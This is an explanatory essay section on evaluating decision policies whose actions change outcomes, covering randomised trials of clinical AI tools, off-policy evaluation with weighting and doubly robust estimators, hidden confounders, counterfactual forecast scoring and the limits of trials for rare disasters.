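Past forecasts and weather records are enough to evaluate a policy for carrying an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. A user who knows how much each kind of mistake matters to them can use a task-specific score such as net benefit. When an action or a published forecast can change the outcome, someone has to take the action or publish the forecast before anyone can observe its effect. Where mistakes are harmless, developers can easily do this by replaying an agent from the same point, running a pilot, or letting a car drive itself in a simulator.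 Policies that affect patients need other methods.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups differ on average only in what the researchers gave them. To test a decision system, researchers should randomly assign the use of the system, not just the treatment it recommends. A trial of an antibiotic shows what the drug does for patients who get it, but not the effect of software that recommends the drug, because doctors might have prescribed it anyway or might ignore the advice.

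Comparing cases where staff acted on the advice with cases where they didn't would reintroduce confounding. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours than among the others. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both factors also affect survival.

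Doctors who use a system learn from it, so they can't easily treat every second patient as if they had never used it. Trials can therefore randomise clinicians or whole institutions instead of individual patients, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, in random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for such a trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

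*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For 52 of the 103, the medical records software included AI Consult, a tool that used the language model GPT-4o to check their entries and offer advice. The other 51 used the same software without the tool.

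Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups of officers worked at different clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. The researchers estimated the tool's effect as between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

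The tool looked much better when experts reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same clinics, covered 39,849 visits. Diagnostic and treatment errors fell, but the outcomes patients reported did not differ significantly.

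The effect on patients also depended on what officers did with the advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. Testing the advice alone would not have shown how often officers followed it. The trial tested GPT-4o, which was already far behind the best models when the results came out, so newer models might help patients more.

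A much larger Swedish trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was the same.

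The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not establish whether AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the system cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, so it may be worth using anyway.

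Randomized trials can also measure the effects of forecasts that change outcomes. A hospital can show a risk score to randomly chosen caregivers, as Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. A forecast that everybody reads is harder to test. A regulator could publish ratings for a random half of a country's small banks, but nobody can hold the same election both with and without a published poll.

### Estimating a policy's value from records

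When a trial would be too slow or too dangerous, researchers can try to estimate a policy's value from records made under a different policy. This is called off-policy evaluation.

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 50, of whom 45 recovered | 450, of whom 360 recovered |
| 500 severe cases | 250, of whom 100 recovered | 250, of whom 50 recovered |

Overall, 48% of treated patients and 59% of untreated patients recovered. As with the rain dances, a forecaster who knew only who was treated and gave these figures as the chances of recovery would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who used them to choose treatments would treat nobody.

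Yet treated patients did better among both mild and severe cases. Among mild cases, 90% recovered with treatment and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 40% recovered with treatment and 20% without it. The totals make the treatment look harmful because the doctors mostly treated severe cases.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. The doctors treated 10% of the mild cases, so each treated mild patient counts as ten. They treated half of the severe cases, so each treated severe patient counts as two. If everyone got the treatment, the expected number of recoveries would be

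45/0.1 + 100/0.5 = 650,

or 65% of the 1,000 patients. If no one did, it would be

360/0.9 + 50/0.5 = 500,

or 50%. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 points, although the raw figures suggested that it lowers it by 10.

The method works for any policy. Let x be what the records contain about a patient, p(a | x) the probability that the doctors chose action a, and π(a | x) the probability that the new policy would choose it. The evaluator multiplies each recorded outcome by π(a | x)/p(a | x) and averages over all the records. If m(x, a) is the expected outcome of action a for patients like x, the weighted average for those patients is

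Σₐ p(a | x) × [π(a | x)/p(a | x)] × m(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) m(x, a).

The doctors' probabilities cancel, as in the decision markets, leaving the average outcome under the new policy. For example, treating only severe cases would lead to 400 + 200 = 600 recoveries, or 60%.

Another approach, the direct method, is to fit a model of m(x, a) and average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain that this tends to be biased, because outcomes are hard to model, while weighting tends to be imprecise. They combine the two in what is called a doubly robust estimator. Let m̂ and p̂ be the estimates of m and p, and let π(x) be the action the new policy takes. The estimator averages

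m̂(x, π(x)) + 1[a = π(x)] × (y − m̂(x, a))/p̂(a | x)

over the records, where y is the outcome and 1[a = π(x)] is 1 if the doctors took the same action as the new policy would and 0 otherwise. The first part is the direct method's prediction. The second uses the prediction errors on patients who got that action to correct it.

Suppose the outcome model is the misleading forecaster, which predicts a 48% chance of recovery for every treated patient. This implies about 24 recoveries among the treated mild patients, 21 too few, and about 121 among the treated severe patients, 21 too many. Weighting these errors by 10 and 2 gives a correction of about 17 points, which raises the estimate from 48% to 65%.

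If the outcome model is right but the evaluator wrongly assumes that the doctors treated 30% of patients regardless of severity, weighting alone gives 48%. The doubly robust estimate is still 65%, because on average the outcome model leaves no errors to weight. If both models ignore severity, the doubly robust estimate is also 48%. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right.

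### When the records are too thin

For every action the new policy might take, the records must include similar patients who received it. If the doctors had never treated a mild case, the recovery rate of mild patients with treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the overall rate if everyone were treated could be anything from 20% to 70%. Weighting would add up only the severe patients and return 20%, as if no mild patient would recover, with nothing in the result to show that data were missing.

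If an action is rare but not absent, the estimate is right on average, though imprecise. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, when records of 1,000 patients are used to estimate what the recovery rate would be if everyone got the treatment. These figures hold if the treatment probabilities are known and, for the last column, if the outcome model is also right.

| Mild cases treated in the records | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
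|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 21 | 6.9 |

In the last row, about five patients determine half of the answer, and weighting alone could easily miss a 15-point benefit. An organisation that expects to evaluate new policies can prepare by taking less favoured actions a little more often. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set the probability of each action.

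The problem is worse for policies that make many decisions, because the weights multiply. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined policies for treating sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. They had records of 19,275 intensive care patients, with a decision every four hours and about 13 per patient. If doctors choose the same treatment as a new policy half the time, only one record in 8,192 matches the policy at all 13 decisions, which leaves two or three patients.

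In tests of a learned policy for treating patients, a policy's true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but simple weighting gave estimates that varied far beyond that range. More stable methods gave similar median values for the learned policy, the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. An estimate from a model of the patients put the learned policy's value at 70, although a policy under which nobody died would have been worth only about 50.

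The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had been treated aggressively and many had died, so the records contained many deaths after treatment but hardly any examples of what happens without it. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that off-policy evaluation could overestimate the value of never treating critical patients for the same reason.

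Newer work still has these difficulties. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to propose treatments as doctors would, and a separate model to choose the proposal with the best estimated long-term result. Survival counted as 1 and death as −1. On the records of 500 patients, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

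Taken literally, that difference means saving about 11 more patients in every 100, when only 15 in every 100 died. Under the same method, random treatment scored −1.498, worse than if every patient had died, while an outcome model estimated its value at +0.395. At a second hospital, the new policy's advantage was 0.058, with an interval that included zero. Pei and colleagues caution that a few records receive most of the weight whenever a policy departs from what the doctors did.

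Language models also make long sequences of decisions, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that small differences per token can accumulate until two models' response distributions hardly overlap. But *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that developers can usually just run the new model, because generating text is cheap and only expert grading is expensive. With an agent that spends money or treats patients, however, running it is the risky part.

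### Hidden confounders

The records must also include every confounder. If the hospital had not recorded severity, neither the weights nor the outcome model could account for it, and every method above would give 48% with treatment and 59% without. Data from more patients would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so someone has to argue that they do from medical knowledge.

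*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a spurious gain can look. Rhee used a Korean registry with 44,894 eligible patients to train a policy that chose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Rhee estimated the policy's value with an outcome model because some drugs were so rare in the records that weighting would have left an effective sample of about 94 patients. On one version of the outcome measure, the policy's estimated value was better than that of the doctors' choices (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only a very strong hidden confounder could explain the gain.

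Rhee then took each patient's outcome and subtracted the value predicted from their condition on arrival. The estimated gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). In principle, subtracting something fixed before treatment doesn't change the difference between two policies, so the first estimate probably included differences in how ill the patients were. The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee puts that at no more than 27%, too little to explain a fall of three quarters.

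### Scoring forecasts under a stated treatment

A doctor may need to know a particular patient's chance of recovery with and without the treatment, which a policy's average value doesn't give her. If we test forecasts of recovery with treatment on only the patients who got it, the test favours the wrong forecasts. Suppose one model predicts a 48% chance of recovery for every patient who gets the treatment and another predicts 65%.

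| Forecast with treatment | Brier score, patients who got the treatment | Brier score, if everyone had got it |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 65% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The 48% forecast scores better on the patients who got the treatment because five sixths of them were severe cases. The last column uses the same patients but weights them to represent everyone. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give the general formula. For treatment a and forecast f, the score is the average over all patients of

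1[A = a]/p(a | x) × (Y − f)²,

where A is the treatment the patient got and Y the outcome. They also give a doubly robust version and methods for AUC and calibration. The forecasting model doesn't need to use every confounder, as long as the evaluator has them for the weights. A hospital could therefore test a simple model that relies on age and blood pressure by using much more detailed records. The assumptions are the same as for off-policy evaluation, so a hidden confounder would distort these scores too.

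Many treatments last for months, and patients stop or switch partway through. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, follow each patient only until the patient departs from the treatment plan being studied, then give more weight to similar patients who kept to it. They applied the method to forecasts that support decisions about who gets a donated liver. They also cite a review that found 13 studies of predictions under interventions, none of which had assessed how well its predictions performed.

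Ordinary risk calculators are not built for such questions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of heart disease often associate blood pressure drugs with higher risk, although the drugs reduce it. Developers can replace that association with the effect found in trials, but the model then counts the drug's benefit twice at the next visit. If the drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130, the model lowers its forecast once for the drug and again for the lower reading. Keeping the reading from before treatment in the model solves this. In records of 4 million people in the UK, it made the forecasts consistent between visits without making the model worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

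### Are the predicted effects calibrated?

Some models predict the effect of a treatment directly. Nobody can observe the effect on one patient, who either gets the treatment or doesn't, but researchers can use a randomised trial to check the predictions for groups of patients. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, consider treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome. Predicted effects are calibrated if, among patients with a predicted effect of z, the rate of the bad outcome is lower by z in the treated group than in the control group.

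Earlier checks sorted patients into groups by predicted effect or fitted a smooth curve, and the results depended on the number of groups or the amount of smoothing. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead order patients from smallest to largest predicted effect and keep a running total of the prediction errors. The total fluctuates randomly around zero if the predictions are calibrated, but drifts if they are too high or too low over some range. A statistical test can then show whether the drift is larger than expected by chance.

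A model can estimate a treatment's effect well even if it predicts risks badly. If it overstates every patient's chance of recovery by 10 points, both with and without treatment, the errors cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. Such a model would do poorly on log loss but could still show whom to treat.

Predicted effects can be calibrated without showing who benefits most, just as rain forecasts can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In the hospital example, the treatment adds 10 points to the recovery rate of mild cases and 20 points to that of severe cases. Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, so a model that predicts 15 points for everyone is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the side effects are as bad as a 12-point fall in the recovery rate. A doctor who relied on this model would treat everyone, for an average net gain of 3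 points across all patients, although treating only the severe cases would raise that average to 4.

### Averages and rare disasters

Trials and off-policy estimates usually measure averages, and a rare disaster can dominate an average without appearing in the data. Suppose an AI agent saves €10 on each task but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each time of doing €5 million of damage. It loses an average of €40 per task. In a trial of 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the agent appears to save €10 per task.

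If a disaster has not happened in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. A trial of 10,000 tasks without a disaster is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate here. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without a disaster, assuming that future tasks resemble those in the trial.

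Medical trials have the same problem. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it went to hospital or died. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. The Swedish trial had more than 100,000 participants, but its results were still compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise.

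Old records rarely help estimate how often a policy would cause a disaster. If nobody has taken the dangerous action, the records contain no cases to weight, and if they contain a single disaster with a weight of 100, the estimate depends almost entirely on it. Simulators can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality. If a car hits a pedestrian in 2 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, and such emergencies occur once every million kilometres, the implied rate is 2 collisions per billion kilometres. Both the simulated collision rate and the frequency of emergencies have to be accurate, and the calculation leaves out any disaster that nobody thought to simulate.

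A good average may not be enough either. If the agent had a 1 in a million chance of doing €5 million of damage on each task, it would gain €5 per task on average. But over 100,000 tasks, it would have about a 10% chance of causing such a loss, and a company that the loss would bankrupt might reasonably refuse to use it.

### What predictive scores are still good for

Calibration and log loss are easy to compute from existing records, so it makes sense to use them to find faults before a trial starts. A hospital can record a new model's forecasts without showing them to anyone. The forecasts then can't affect the patients' care, so the scores can be interpreted in the usual way. If the model is badly calibrated at this hospital, or gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, the developers can look for a cause before any patient is at risk, such as a laboratory that reports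 results in different units or patients unlike those in the training data.

Good forecasts also make the trial more precise. Researchers can predict each patient's outcome from information recorded before the trial, subtract the prediction from the actual outcome, and compare the differences across the two groups. If the predictions account for half the variation in outcomes, the trial needs about half as many patients for the same precision.

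*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) tests language models for this purpose in three case studies. Most of the improvement in precision came from using the models to turn text and other unusual data into numbers, although their general knowledge sometimes helped too. A language model is safe to use this way even if its predictions are unreliable, because random assignment spreads its errors evenly over both groups.
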